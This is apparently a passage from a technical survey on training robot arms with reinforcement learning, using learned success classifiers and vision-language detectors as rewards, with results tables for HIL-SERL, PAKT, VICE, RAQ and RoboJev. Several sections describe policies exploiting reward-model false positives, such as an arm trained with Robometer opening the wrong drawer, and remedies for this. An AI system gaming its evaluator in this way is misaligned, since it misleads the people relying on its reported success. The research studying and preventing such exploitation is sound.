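In SERL's tests, the arm learned to route the cable in 31 minutes with a classifier as its reward. Learning to move an object from one bin to another and back took 105 minutes and used two policies, one for each direction. Each policy had its own reward, so labels also specified what counted as putting the object back successfully. With the hand-written reward, the arm learned to insert the circuit-board component in 20 minutes. The policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each task. These times do not show which kind of reward leads to faster learning, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

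SERL gave the algorithm 20 human demonstrations per task. HIL-SERL added corrections, in which a person takes over the arm during training when it gets stuck or seems about to fail. The table compares HIL-SERL with imitation learning on six of the paper's tasks.

| Task | What judges success | Classifier accuracy | Training time | Success rate | Success rate with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
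| Insert a memory module | Classifier, two wrist cameras | 97% | 1.5 hours | 100% | 29% |
| Pick up and insert a USB connector | Classifier, one side camera | 96% | 2.5 hours | 100% | 26% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | Classifier, two wrist cameras and one side camera | 98% | 2 hours | 100% | 41% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | Classifier, two side cameras | 96% | 6 hours | 100% | 2% |
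| Flip an object in a pan | Classifier, one wrist camera | 97% | 1 hour | 100% | 46% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | A person | Not applicable | 1.25 hours | 100% | 8% |

Each success rate comes from 100 trials. For the first four tasks, the imitation policy trained on as many episodes as HIL-SERL, with a comparable number of corrections, so the success reward added to what a policy could learn by copying the operator. For the last two tasks, the imitation policy learned from demonstrations alone.

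Luo, Xu and colleagues did not compare their classifiers with hand-written dense rewards. They avoided reward shaping because it takes a long time to design for each task and, in their view, is not feasible for some complex ones. They still hand-coded part of the reward, subtracting a small penalty for each gripper action in grasping tasks so that the policy would not open and close the gripper needlessly.

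Human help was also essential, because the classifier can detect a success but can't demonstrate how to reach one. Without demonstrations or corrections, HIL-SERL had a success rate of 0% on all three tasks where Luo, Xu and colleagues tried this. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, its success rate was 100% at flipping the object, 48% at inserting the memory module and 0% at fitting the dashboard panel.

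A different group tested the recipe in PAKT. Johannsmeier and Narang trained an arm on four assembly tasks and evaluated each policy in 100 attempts. The arm succeeded in 100% of attempts at inserting a peg, 98% for a memory module, 99% for a fixture that goes into an electronics tray, and 99% for a busbar, a metal part that carries current across the tray. Successful attempts took 2 to 4 seconds on average.

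They also ran HIL-SERL on the same tasks. It reached 88% on the memory module, averaged over five training runs, compared with the 100% that Luo, Xu and colleagues had reported for their own setup. It reached 85% on the busbar in a single run. Both systems used the same kind of classifier reward, so a good classifier does not guarantee a good policy if other parts of the system limit the arm. The difference in success seems to come from PAKT's motion controller. A hybrid that combined this controller with HIL-SERL's SpaceMouse reached 99% on the memory module and 98% on the busbar. Letting the operator guide the arm by hand, PAKT's other change, shortened the demonstrations and reduced the number of corrections but left the success rate about the same.

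*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) used success labels without training a classifier. In seven of its eight real-robot tasks, including folding a towel, folding a box and pouring, a person watched each training episode and pressed a key when the robot succeeded. The keypress gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. An episode that ran out of time or needed a safety stop got 0. Small penalties for each step and for jittery movement encouraged the robot to work quickly and smoothly.

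The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 evaluation episodes across the eight tasks. Training had begun by imitating human demonstrations, and the better of two imitation methods averaged a 68% success rate on its own. Labels seem most useful for tasks like towel folding, since a folded towel is easy to recognise but hard to describe in coordinates.

For the eighth task, pushing a T-shaped block into a target pose, Lei and colleagues chose a dense hand-written reward because the task needs continuous, precise control. The code penalizes the error in the block's pose, any step in which the block barely moves, and abrupt changes in action.

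### How much labelling one task takes

According to *FLORA* (2026), which presents models for labelling robot data, simulators label success automatically, while on real robots a person labels each episode. For example, training on the Jenga task took 10,000 steps in episodes of 20 steps, so a person had to judge about 500 attempts. Each episode ran to its full length, and the person judged it at the end.

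With a classifier, people do most of the labelling before training starts. HIL-SERL's run for the memory module had 32,000 steps, with at most 100 steps per episode, so someone labelling by hand would have had to judge at least 320 episodes. Five minutes of labelled teleoperation replaced those judgements. The saving is limited because a person still has to watch the arm to correct it. A classifier would save more work if the robot trained alone, but then nobody would be there to notice a policy exploiting the classifier.

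RLinf's keypress method also lets one person steer the arm and label frames in the same session. The operator presses "c" to mark the current frame as a success and "a" to mark it as a failure. The example configuration stops after 50 success frames and 150 failure frames, holds back a fifth of them for validation, and keeps at most two failures per success for training. Afterwards the operator can drive the arm while the screen shows the classifier's probability at every step, and look for false positives before any policy trains on the reward.

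RLinf can also label frames automatically by checking whether the arm has reached a preset pose and stayed there. This removes the need for keypresses, but it only works when the target is in a fixed, known place. A hand-written pose check could then serve as the reward itself, as it did for SERL's circuit board task. Human labels are more useful when the gripper's pose does not show whether the task succeeded.

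Earlier work had suggested that a few demonstrations could be enough to train a success classifier. In *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations*, Mohtasib, Ghalamzan and colleagues (2021) guided a Pepper robot's hands through five kitchen tasks, with five demonstrations of each. At the end of each demonstration, the person touched a sensor on the robot's head. Frames before the touch were labelled as failures and frames after it as successes, so five touches produced about 1,100 to 1,700 labelled frames per task. Using ten demonstrations instead of five improved the classifiers only slightly.

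Those classifiers were less reliable when the scene changed. With unfamiliar objects on the table and different backgrounds, a standard image classifier was 82.4% accurate on average. Always answering "failure" would have been about 68% accurate, because about 68% of the test frames showed failures.

Mohtasib and colleagues raised the accuracy to 97.3% by also training the network to estimate how much of the demonstration had passed and by using domain adaptation. Domain adaptation trained the network to produce similar internal features for images from the old and new conditions. It needs images from the new scene, but not labels for them. Mohtasib and colleagues tested the classifiers but did not train a policy with them.

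Each new task requires new labels. Johannsmeier and Narang trained a separate classifier for each of their four tasks, because success looks different in each, and needed about 18,000 labelled frames in total. A detector that takes the task as a written instruction could avoid this repetition, but only if it can distinguish a fully inserted memory module from one a millimetre short.

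## How a policy fools a success classifier, and two ways to prevent it

A success classifier can be accurate on test images and still fail as a reward, because training the policy changes which images the classifier receives. In *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a robot arm had to push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward was the success probability from a fixed classifier. The arm ended up in an odd position where the classifier output 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The classifier's training data contained no failures of that kind.

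### Why accuracy on test images is not enough

A classifier trained on labelled images is reliable on similar images, but its output on very different images can be high or low more or less by chance. Test images usually come from the same demonstrations as the training images, so testing rarely reveals this problem.

When a classifier's output is the reward, reinforcement learning searches for states that score highly. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives a high score to one in 1,000 of the states that its training images don't cover. An arm that moved randomly through such states for 6,000 steps would meet about six of these errors. Each one brings as much reward as a real success, so the algorithm makes the actions that led to it more likely. The policy then returns to these states more often, and false positives can grow from 0.1% of its experience to most of it.

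The failure images often come from an arm that moves at random and seldom ends up near the goal. A classifier trained on them may therefore label an image a success whenever the arm is near the goal, even if the object isn't. Singh and colleagues argue that a policy can exploit a fixed classifier unless the classifier's failure images cover every part of the state space.

HIL-SERL and PAKT also kept their classifiers fixed and reached high success rates, which suggests that a fixed classifier can be enough. Human demonstrations and corrections probably kept their policies close to familiar states, and the extra frames of near misses and known errors probably helped too.

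### VICE: the policy's own states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed collecting the missing failures while the policy trains. Their method, VICE, needs only examples of success from the user. After setting up an untrained policy and classifier, it repeats three steps:

1. The current policy acts, and the system records the states and actions.
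2. The classifier trains to separate the user's success examples from the policy's recent states and actions.
3. The reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, using the new classifier as the reward.

If the policy finds an odd arm position with a high score, images of that position are added to the failures in the next round. None of the user's examples show that position, so its score falls and the reward disappears. A state that matches the user's examples appears among both the successes and the failures, so it keeps a higher score. The procedure resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

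VICE treats success as an event that happens with some probability at each step, and the reward is again the logarithm of that probability. To learn the probability, Fu and colleagues give the classifier, also called a discriminator, a fixed form:

D(s, a) = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s, and p(s, a) is the output of a neural network. D is the estimated probability that the state and action came from the user's examples rather than the policy. If p and π are both 0.2, D is 0.5. If π rises to 0.8, D falls to 0.2, because the policy now produces that pair more often.

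Rearranging the formula separates the success probability from the policy's habits:

log D − log(1 − D) = log p(s, a) − log π(a|s)

The first term on the right is the reward for success. The second is larger for actions that the policy rarely chooses, so it keeps the agent exploring.

### Success at one step or at every step

A VICE user also has to choose when the event should happen. The ALL objective is for tasks where it should happen at every step, such as balancing. ANY is for tasks where it should happen at least once, such as pushing a mug to a coaster. AT is for tasks where it should happen at a specific step, such as the last one.

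For an episode with success probabilities p₁ to p_T, and treating the steps as independent, the two main objectives are:

ALL = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

ANY = log[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T)]

The table compares two invented ten-step episodes. For ANY, it gives the probability inside the logarithm, which is easier to read and ranks the episodes in the same order.

| Episode | Probability of at least one success (ANY) | Sum of log-probabilities (ALL) |
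|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 at every step | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65 | −23.0 |
| p = 0.9 at one step, 0.01 at the other nine | 1 − 0.1 × 0.99⁹ = 0.91 | −41.6 |

The second episode is better under ANY but much worse under ALL. So a policy trained with ALL would learn to stay moderately close to success, while one trained with ANY would learn to get very close once.

ALL is ordinary reinforcement learning with log p as the reward, plus the bonus for varied actions. ANY needs a different update, because later steps matter only if success has not happened yet. If B is the probability of at least one success from the next step onward, the probability from the current step onward is p + (1 − p)B. In the first episode, the last nine steps have a 0.61 chance of at least one success, so the chance for the whole episode is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.61 = 0.65.

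ANY is also more sensitive than ALL to a brief false positive. If p is 0.01 at all ten steps, the chance of at least one success is about 0.10, and a single wrong score of 0.9 raises it to 0.91. Under ALL, the same error raises the total from −46.1 to −41.6, far below the maximum of 0. The policy would have to stay in the misjudged state to gain much more.

Fu and colleagues tested the ANY and ALL objectives on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target, with the probability of success defined as a function of distance. The block's average distance from the target was similar under ANY (0.61) and ALL (0.59), but its minimum distance was smaller under ANY (0.25) than under ALL (0.36), as the theory predicts. They report the same pattern for a simulated running robot, but those figures are hard to interpret because the minimum distance under ALL (2.01) is larger than the average (1.33).

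### VICE against a fixed classifier and the true reward

For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained a fixed classifier on success examples and on states from a random policy. They also trained policies with the true binary reward, which is 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. In the Pusher task, an arm must push a cylinder to a goal, and in Maze, a point must move through a small maze. The policy receives camera images in both tasks. In Ant, a four-legged robot must crawl to a goal 3 m away, and the policy receives joint angles and coordinates.

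The table gives the final distance to the goal under ALL, averaged over five runs. Lower is better.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

VICE ended closer to the goal than the fixed classifier on every task. With the fixed classifier, the ant hardly got closer to the goal. Switching from ALL to ANY changed VICE's distances from the goal by no more than 0.03, so the choice of objective mattered much less here than the source of the failure examples.

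On Pusher and Ant, VICE also did better than the true binary reward, even though the binary reward is always correct. The binary reward is sparse, so it gives no guidance until the agent first reaches the goal region by chance. The success examples give VICE information about the goal from the start, and the classifier's output can rise as the cylinder gets closer to the goal. Fu and colleagues call this a shaping effect. The size of the advantage on Ant is uncertain because the runs with the binary reward varied widely.

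On Maze, the true binary reward did better. This is likely because a point moving through a small maze often reaches the goal by chance, so it needs little guidance, and a learned reward's errors hurt more than its guidance helps.

Fu and colleagues also compared VICE on Pusher with a dense reward that they wrote by hand:

r = −0.2 × (distance from arm to cylinder) − (distance from cylinder to goal)

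If the arm is 0.3 from the cylinder and the cylinder is 0.4 from the goal, the reward is −0.06 − 0.4 = −0.46. The first term rewards moving the arm toward the cylinder, and the larger weight on the second makes delivery more important. VICE performed about as well as this reward, which is a good result for a method that learns only from examples. However, it also shows that one line of code was enough when the simulator supplied the cylinder's position.

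VICE was too slow for a real robot in this form because it used each batch of experience for only one policy update before collecting a new batch. On Pusher, 1,000 updates with 10,000 steps each come to 10 million steps. At about 0.87 seconds per step, the pace of the mug experiment described below, a real arm would need about 100 days.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring state

Singh and colleagues reduced both the robot time and the number of success examples needed. Their first change, which they call reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), was to ask a person about a few of the states the robot reached during training. At fixed intervals, the system shows the user one image, and the user says whether it shows a success.

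Asking the user about every image would amount to having them supply the reward by hand, so the method has to select which images to ask about. Singh and colleagues choose the image with the highest predicted success since the last query, because training pushes the policy toward high scores and only a state that the classifier scores as a success can be a false positive. They found that a common alternative, asking about the image whose label is most uncertain (a probability near 0.5), did not work well.

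Suppose the classifier gives a success probability of 0.97 to an oddly placed arm, 0.5 to a mug at the edge of the coaster and 0.02 to an untouched mug. RAQ selects the first image for labeling. If the label is "failure", the classifier can correct the error that the policy is most likely to exploit. If the label is "success", the classifier gains a success image, which is rare early in training. The untouched mug would almost certainly be labeled a failure, which would change the classifier very little.

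RAQ adds each queried image to the training data whether the answer is "yes" or "no". VICE-RAQ, which combines queries with VICE, adds the image only if the answer is "yes", because VICE already counts every visited state as a failure. The queries in VICE-RAQ therefore mainly supply new successes, and most of the protection against exploitation comes from counting the policy's own states as failures.

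The other main change was to reuse old experience. The system stores all past steps in a replay buffer, and both the policy and the classifier train on samples from it. The system recalculates the reward each time it reuses a step, because the classifier keeps changing and an old reward may come from an error that later training has corrected. The VICE formula also needs an action for every success example. A photograph of a mug on a coaster has none, so the system samples one from the current policy.

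Singh and colleagues used mixup, the blending of images described earlier, to make the classifier's output change gradually. For two images A and B, the blend is:

image = λ × A + (1 − λ) × B

label = λ × label of A + (1 − λ) × label of B

In the experiments, λ was equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If A is a success, B is a failure and λ is 0.7, the blended image has the label 0.7. Blending an image of a mug at its starting point with one of the mug on the coaster produces two faint mugs rather than one mug halfway between them. The method therefore only indirectly encourages a gradual reward along the mug's real path, which may be why it helped with some tasks but not with pushing.

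### Three tasks on a real arm

Singh and colleagues tested four methods on a real Sawyer arm, with camera images as the only input. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, or put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The user provided 80 success images per task. The table gives success rates over 10 trials.

| Task | Queries | Robot time | VICE-RAQ | Queries alone (RAQ) | VICE alone | Fixed classifier |
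|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Shelve a book | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The fixed classifier failed on all three tasks. Either remedy was enough for the cloth task, but only VICE-RAQ worked reliably on all three. The user labelled between 0.2% and 0.4% of the states the robot visited. Including the initial images, 105 to 155 human judgements per task replaced a reward that code would otherwise have had to compute at thousands of steps.

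Ten trials are few enough for chance to affect the results, since a policy with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all ten about 6% of the time. The result for VICE alone at pushing also looks unusual, because it solved the pushing task in all five training runs in simulation. The simulated experiments support the overall ranking on harder tasks. At opening a door, VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% success across five runs, while VICE and RAQ each succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The fixed classifier and the true sparse reward failed in almost every run.

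The bookshelf task, like the pan task in HIL-SERL, had several acceptable outcomes because the shelf had more than one empty slot. The images showed books in different slots, and the trained policy usually chose the slot nearest to the arm's starting position. A reward based on similarity to one goal image would have trained the policy to put every book in the same slot.

Singh and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward on the cloth task, based on the distance from the gripper to a target position. The policy received only the gripper's position as input. The arm moved to the target in a straight line, which left the cloth badly draped. This is a weak test of hand-written rewards because neither the reward nor the policy had any information about the cloth. An engineer could have rewarded the gripper for following a curved path, or measured the cloth with a vision system.

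### When real successes count as failures

VICE labels every state the policy visits as a failure, even when the robot has succeeded. This does little harm at first, because an untrained policy rarely succeeds, but it matters more as the policy improves.

Suppose each training batch contains equal numbers of user examples and policy states, and the classifier can detect only whether the mug is on the coaster. If a share q of the policy's states are real successes, the classifier's best output for a success is 1 / (1 + q). That is 0.95 when q is 5%, 0.67 when q is 50% and 0.50 when every state is a success. The reward for success shrinks as q rises, but failures still get 0, so successes continue to rank above them.

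A neural network classifier can also go wrong by relying on incidental differences between the success photographs and the robot's own images. If the user took the photographs in the morning and the robot trains in the afternoon, the network can tell them apart by their lighting. Real successes in the afternoon would then earn almost no reward. VICE's formula corrects for how often the policy chooses each action, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully correct for how often the policy visits each state.

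In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in a closely related method that learns from full demonstrations. Their agent followed written instructions in a simple grid world. They used the true reward to remove successful episodes from the failure data, without showing that reward to the agent. The agent then needed at most a tenth as much experience to learn. This test isolates the cause of the effect, though its size may differ for camera images and real robots.

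The true reward is not available in practice, so Żołna and colleagues created failures by pairing an episode with the wrong instruction. A video of an agent going to a yellow key is a success for "go to the yellow key" and almost always a failure for a different instruction. This largely removes successes mislabelled as failures, but it requires several tasks. It also means the classifier no longer sees the agent's attempts with their real instructions, so the agent could again exploit the classifier's errors. Żołna and colleagues therefore added further classifiers to penalise such behaviour.

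A different remedy is to treat the policy's states as unlabelled. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) applied this idea to rewards, and *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) gives the loss as:

L = η E₊[−log R] + Eᵤ[−log(1 − R)] − η E₊[−log(1 − R)]

R is the classifier's output, E₊ is the average over known successes, Eᵤ is the average over unlabelled states, and η is the assumed share of successes. The second term treats all unlabelled states as failures, and the third subtracts the penalty expected from the successes among them.

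For example, suppose 30% of the unlabelled states are successes, and the classifier outputs 0.9 for successes and 0.1 for failures. The second term is 0.3 × 2.30 + 0.7 × 0.11, or about 0.76. Subtracting 0.3 × 2.30 leaves about 0.07, the penalty from the real failures alone. The loss therefore no longer penalizes the classifier for giving the policy's successes high scores.

The correction depends on η. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* sets it to 0.5 throughout, but during online training the share of successes might rise from near 0 to near 1. If the true share in the example were 10% and η were 0.5, the second and third terms would add up to about −0.83. The classifier could then lower its loss by giving ever higher scores to anything that resembles a success, and the policy could exploit it again. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* uses a version of the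 loss that keeps the sum of these two terms from becoming negative.

### When the classifier wins too easily

Adversarial training can also leave the policy without guidance. At the start, the policy's states look so different from the user's examples that the classifier can separate them perfectly. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) notes that distinguishing these states from the examples is easier than reaching the goal, so the reward becomes sparse. To address this, it uses mixup, randomly crops and shifts the images, and limits how sharply the network's output can change. *REBOOT* (2023), which trains a robot hand to manipulate objects, found mixup and a penalty on steep changes in the network's output essential for stable training.

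*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows that standard ways of smoothing a classifier's reward can also mislead an agent. In a two-dimensional maze, a classifier trained to convergence gave almost no reward away from the goal. Common smoothing methods, such as stopping training early, created false peaks in the reward where an agent could get stuck.

One solution is to give unfamiliar states a moderate reward. For each state, the method considers two versions of the classifier, one trained with the state labeled a success and the other with it labeled a failure. The reward is p₁ / (p₁ + p₀), where p₁ is the first version's probability that the state is a success and p₀ is the second version's probability that it is a failure. Both versions can fit the added label when the state is unfamiliar, so the reward is close to 0.5.

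Suppose the classifier treats every state separately, and the policy has visited one state n times without success. Adding one success gives p₁ = 1 / (n + 1), while adding another failure gives p₀ = 1. The reward is therefore 1 / (n + 2), which is 0.50 before the first visit, 0.33 after one and 0.08 after ten. The reward draws the policy to unfamiliar states, but less strongly after each unsuccessful visit. Training two classifiers for every state would be very slow, so Li and colleagues train a network to approximate the result quickly.

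*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) removes the separate reward model. Its classifier estimates whether an action will lead to success later. The training target is 1 for success examples, and for other states it depends on the classifier's estimate at the next step, much as in Wu and colleagues' method.

### Exploitation of current reward models

Vision-language models can provide a reward without task-specific training, but policies can exploit them too. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used one to detect whether a simulated arm had assembled a nut. Over five training runs, the policy collected more and more reward from the model without completing the task. The model often classified attempts as successful too early, for example as soon as the arm lifted the object.

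Gumbsch and colleagues reduce false positives by changing the classifier's written instruction before training starts. A second model repeatedly rewrites the instruction, and the system keeps a new version if it scores better on a few expert demonstrations. The score is the share of failures judged correctly plus 0.01 times the share of successes judged correctly. For placing a can, the new instruction cut false positives from 26.1% to 0%, but it also lowered the share of successes the classifier recognised from 100% to 68.8%.

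The weighting penalizes false positives heavily. The new instruction scores about 1.007, while one that made the model always answer "failure" would score 1.000 and provide no reward. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search several times and keep the best result. Policies trained with the new instructions learned better in simulation, and on a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the success rate matched that of training with a hand-defined reward. However, the failure examples are only the unfinished parts of expert demonstrations, so they don't include odd failures that a policy might discover later. The instruction also stays fixed during training.

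Exploitation can also happen while the success rate rises. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from HIL-SERL's) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward was the success probability from Robometer, the general reward model described earlier. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. With the simulator's true measure of completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

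The effect carried over to a real arm. Luo and colleagues tested each kind of policy in 120 trials, without further training.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

In simulation, Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer almost as high as success, with averages of 0.61 and 0.64, compared with 0.32 over all attempts. An engineer who checked only the success rate would miss this and conclude that Robometer had worked. Its overall accuracy would also look good, because most failures in the data are attempts that achieve little, and Robometer scores those low.

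Those averages explain why both outcomes became more common. Training that keeps the new policy close to the original one ideally multiplies the frequency of each attempt by e^(kr), where r is the reward and k is the strength of the training, and then rescales the frequencies to sum to 1. At first, 17% of attempts were successes, 14% opened the wrong drawer and 69% failed in other ways, with an average score of about 0.18. If every attempt had its group's average score and k were 2, successes would rise to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures to about 23%, while other failures would fall to 47%.

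An undesirable outcome can therefore become more common even if successes score higher, because it only has to score better than the attempts it replaces. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of blocks would lead a robot arm to stack the wrong block. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had picked out and fell from 18% to 0% in the other two.

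The problem affects more than one reward model. RoboReward, from Lee and colleagues, produced a similar rise in wrong-drawer failures. *Robometer* had already reported that RoboReward often gave the maximum score of 5 to a robot that handled the wrong object in a cluttered scene. Robometer's training method has the same weakness. On a set of drawer attempts, its success score passed the threshold for ending an episode in 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes.

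Labelling the policy's own attempts can reveal such errors before training. Luo and colleagues recommend running the original policy 120 to 512 times, labelling the outcomes, and checking whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it would replace. On a real robot, a person could label the videos. Like an active query, this check directs human attention to high-scoring failures, but it does so before the policy can exploit them. It can miss failures that appear only after training changes the policy.

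If the check finds a problem, researchers can also use a simulator to correct the reward. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its starting position, rendered the images again and gave the new images to Robometer. An arm that opened the wrong drawer then got no credit for it, because the drawer appeared closed. With this reward, wrong stacks in the flagged arrangement fell from 20% to 0%, and wrong-drawer failures rose only from 14% to 16%. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. The correction needs no labels, but it doesn't work for a robot that trains on a real table, because nobody can move the objects in a recorded video.

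## One success detector for many tasks

A success classifier, like a piece of reward code, covers one task, so a robot learning fifty tasks needs fifty classifiers. A success detector takes the task as a written instruction, so one model could serve all fifty. A more ambitious claim is that a vision-language model fine-tuned (trained further) on success labels can also judge tasks and scenes that the labels don't cover, so a new task would need only a new instruction.

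The claim that one detector can judge many tasks rests on what the model learned earlier from images and text. A classifier trained for one task with a mug and a coaster has learned only which images of one table count as success. A vision-language model already connects words such as "drawer" and "inside" with what they describe in images of many settings, so it may only need the labels to learn what a finished attempt looks like.

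### Asking whether the agent succeeded

Du and colleagues tested this in 2023 with SuccessVQA, which treats success detection as visual question answering. It pairs each labelled clip with a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and the model learns to answer yes or no. To judge a different task, the user changes the words after "successfully".

Researchers fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained the layers that process images and connect them to text, but not the language layers. Before fine-tuning, Flamingo's accuracy in the simulated household was close to chance, so it needed the success and failure labels.

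The table compares its balanced accuracy with that of a purpose-built detector, which receives the instruction and 32 frames from the whole episode. Both were trained on the same episodes. Humans score about 88%.

| Test episodes | Purpose-built detector | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes of the training tasks | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Training tasks, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New tasks, new agents | 49.9% | 59.3% |

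Neither detector became less accurate when judging new agents, which may solve a known task in an unfamiliar way. This matters when a detector provides the reward, because a policy's behaviour changes as it learns. However, Du and colleagues did not train these agents on the detector's output, so the result is not evidence that the detector would resist exploitation.

In the new tasks, the detector had to handle familiar words in new combinations or words missing from the labels. For example, the training tasks included arranging objects in an arc or a triangle, and one test task was to arrange them in a square. The purpose-built detector did no better than guessing. Flamingo's balanced accuracy was 9 points higher, at 59.3%, but it still made too many errors to be a dependable reward. If it recognised 60% of the successes, it would also pass about 41% of the failures. In 100 attempts with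 10 successes, it would reward 6 successes and 37 failures.

Videos of people doing everyday jobs, such as washing dishes or gardening, were also difficult. Flamingo largely memorised the training clips during fine-tuning, reaching a balanced accuracy of 99% on them but only 62% on clips from new videos.

### When the camera moves

Du and colleagues also tested whether a detector can judge a familiar task in an unfamiliar scene, using their labelled recordings of a real robot arm inserting and removing gears. The purpose-built detectors were six image classifiers, one per task, while a single Flamingo model handled all six tasks.

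An episode counted as a success only if the detector judged its beginning a failure and its end a success. This prevents a gear already in place from counting as an insertion. The table lists balanced accuracy for the purpose-built detector, then for Flamingo.

| Task | Familiar view | Different camera | Extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert small gear | 98.0% / 96.0% | 78.0% / 91.0% | 88.8% / 96.1% |
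| Insert medium gear | 98.4% / 94.4% | 53.1% / 89.8% | 85.0% / 95.6% |
| Insert large gear | 99.1% / 95.0% | 50.9% / 89.7% | 71.8% / 90.6% |
| Remove small gear | 97.3% / 82.1% | 85.8% / 76.7% | 93.6% / 82.4% |
| Remove medium gear | 98.7% / 83.4% | 53.8% / 75.9% | 93.8% / 83.6% |
| Remove large gear | 98.4% / 87.2% | 72.8% / 79.4% | 92.4% / 84.7% |

From the familiar camera angle, the purpose-built detectors were better at every task. When the camera moved from the front of the basket to the back, three of them did little better than guessing, while Flamingo lost at most 8 points. Extra objects in the basket hardly affected Flamingo, but the purpose-built detectors were still better at judging removals. This may be because Flamingo's training data contained five times as many examples of insertion as of removal.

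The figures for the familiar view somewhat overstate accuracy, because that test included all the training episodes as well as 2,076 new ones. The overlap probably matters little for Flamingo, whose accuracy was almost the same with extra objects. For the purpose-built detectors, some of the drop in accuracy may come from judging new episodes rather than from the new view.

A purpose-built classifier is more accurate for one task with a fixed camera, and HIL-SERL's operators needed only about five minutes to collect the images for one. A general detector is more useful when there are many tasks or people often move the cameras, because collecting new images for every change takes a lot of time.

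### Fine-tuning a stronger model

By late 2026, researchers could start from much stronger vision-language models. *RoboJev* presents a detector with 27 billion parameters. It takes in the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. The model assigns a score z to each of two possible answers, "true" and "false", and the software converts the scores into a probability:

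P(success) = e^(z_true / T) / (e^(z_true / T) + e^(z_false / T))

The constant T controls how confident the probabilities are, and was set to 0.9 using separate validation episodes. If the score for "true" is 2 points higher than the score for "false", the probability of success is about 0.90. The released software also adds a correction to each score, but it is too small to matter here.

The training set contains 52,598 episodes from real robots and simulations. Models, rather than people, labelled 10,216 of them, which came from videos that robot owners had shared online. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each estimated the probability of success from four frames, and an episode stayed in the set only if both probabilities were at least 0.9 or both were at most 0.1. If Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had also judged the episode, its answer had to agree. This removes many doubtful labels,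 but an error that all the models share would remain.

Training also used artificial failures, made by cutting a successful video short or pairing a video with the wrong instruction. Each counted half as much as an ordinary example, because some of their labels are wrong. For example, if the instruction is to lift a mug, a video that stops halfway may already show the mug lifted.

Fine-tuning can damage what a model has already learned, so for some of the data, the training method penalised predictions that differed from the starting model's. If the starting model gave a success probability of 0.80, moving to 0.85 would add 0.01 to the loss, and moving to 0.99 would add 0.43.

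The table gives balanced accuracy on recorded episodes. RoboJev and its starting model received the same images, while GPT-6 Astra received only four.

| Test | Episodes | RoboJev | Starting model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar robot | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% | 93.3% |
| Two tasks on that robot with no training episodes | 80 | 92.5% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Unfamiliar laboratories and robots | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% | 77.8% |

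Fine-tuning clearly helped on the familiar robot, but on that robot's two new tasks it only raised the number of correctly judged episodes from 73 to 74. In unfamiliar laboratories, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. RoboJev can judge many new scenes, but this ability seems to come from the starting model rather than the robot labels.

More training cannot help a detector when the video doesn't show whether the attempt succeeded, for example because the gripper hides the mug at the end of the episode. A person labelled 200 shared test videos, one from each of 200 datasets, and for 65 of them could not tell whether the attempt had succeeded. RoboJev was right about 93% of the other 135.

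A detector may also score the same attempt differently when the instruction is reworded, for example from "put the mug on the coaster" to "place the cup on the mat". Reward models are known to have this weakness, and *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines it. RoboJev's developer did not test for it.

### Ranking attempts without a threshold

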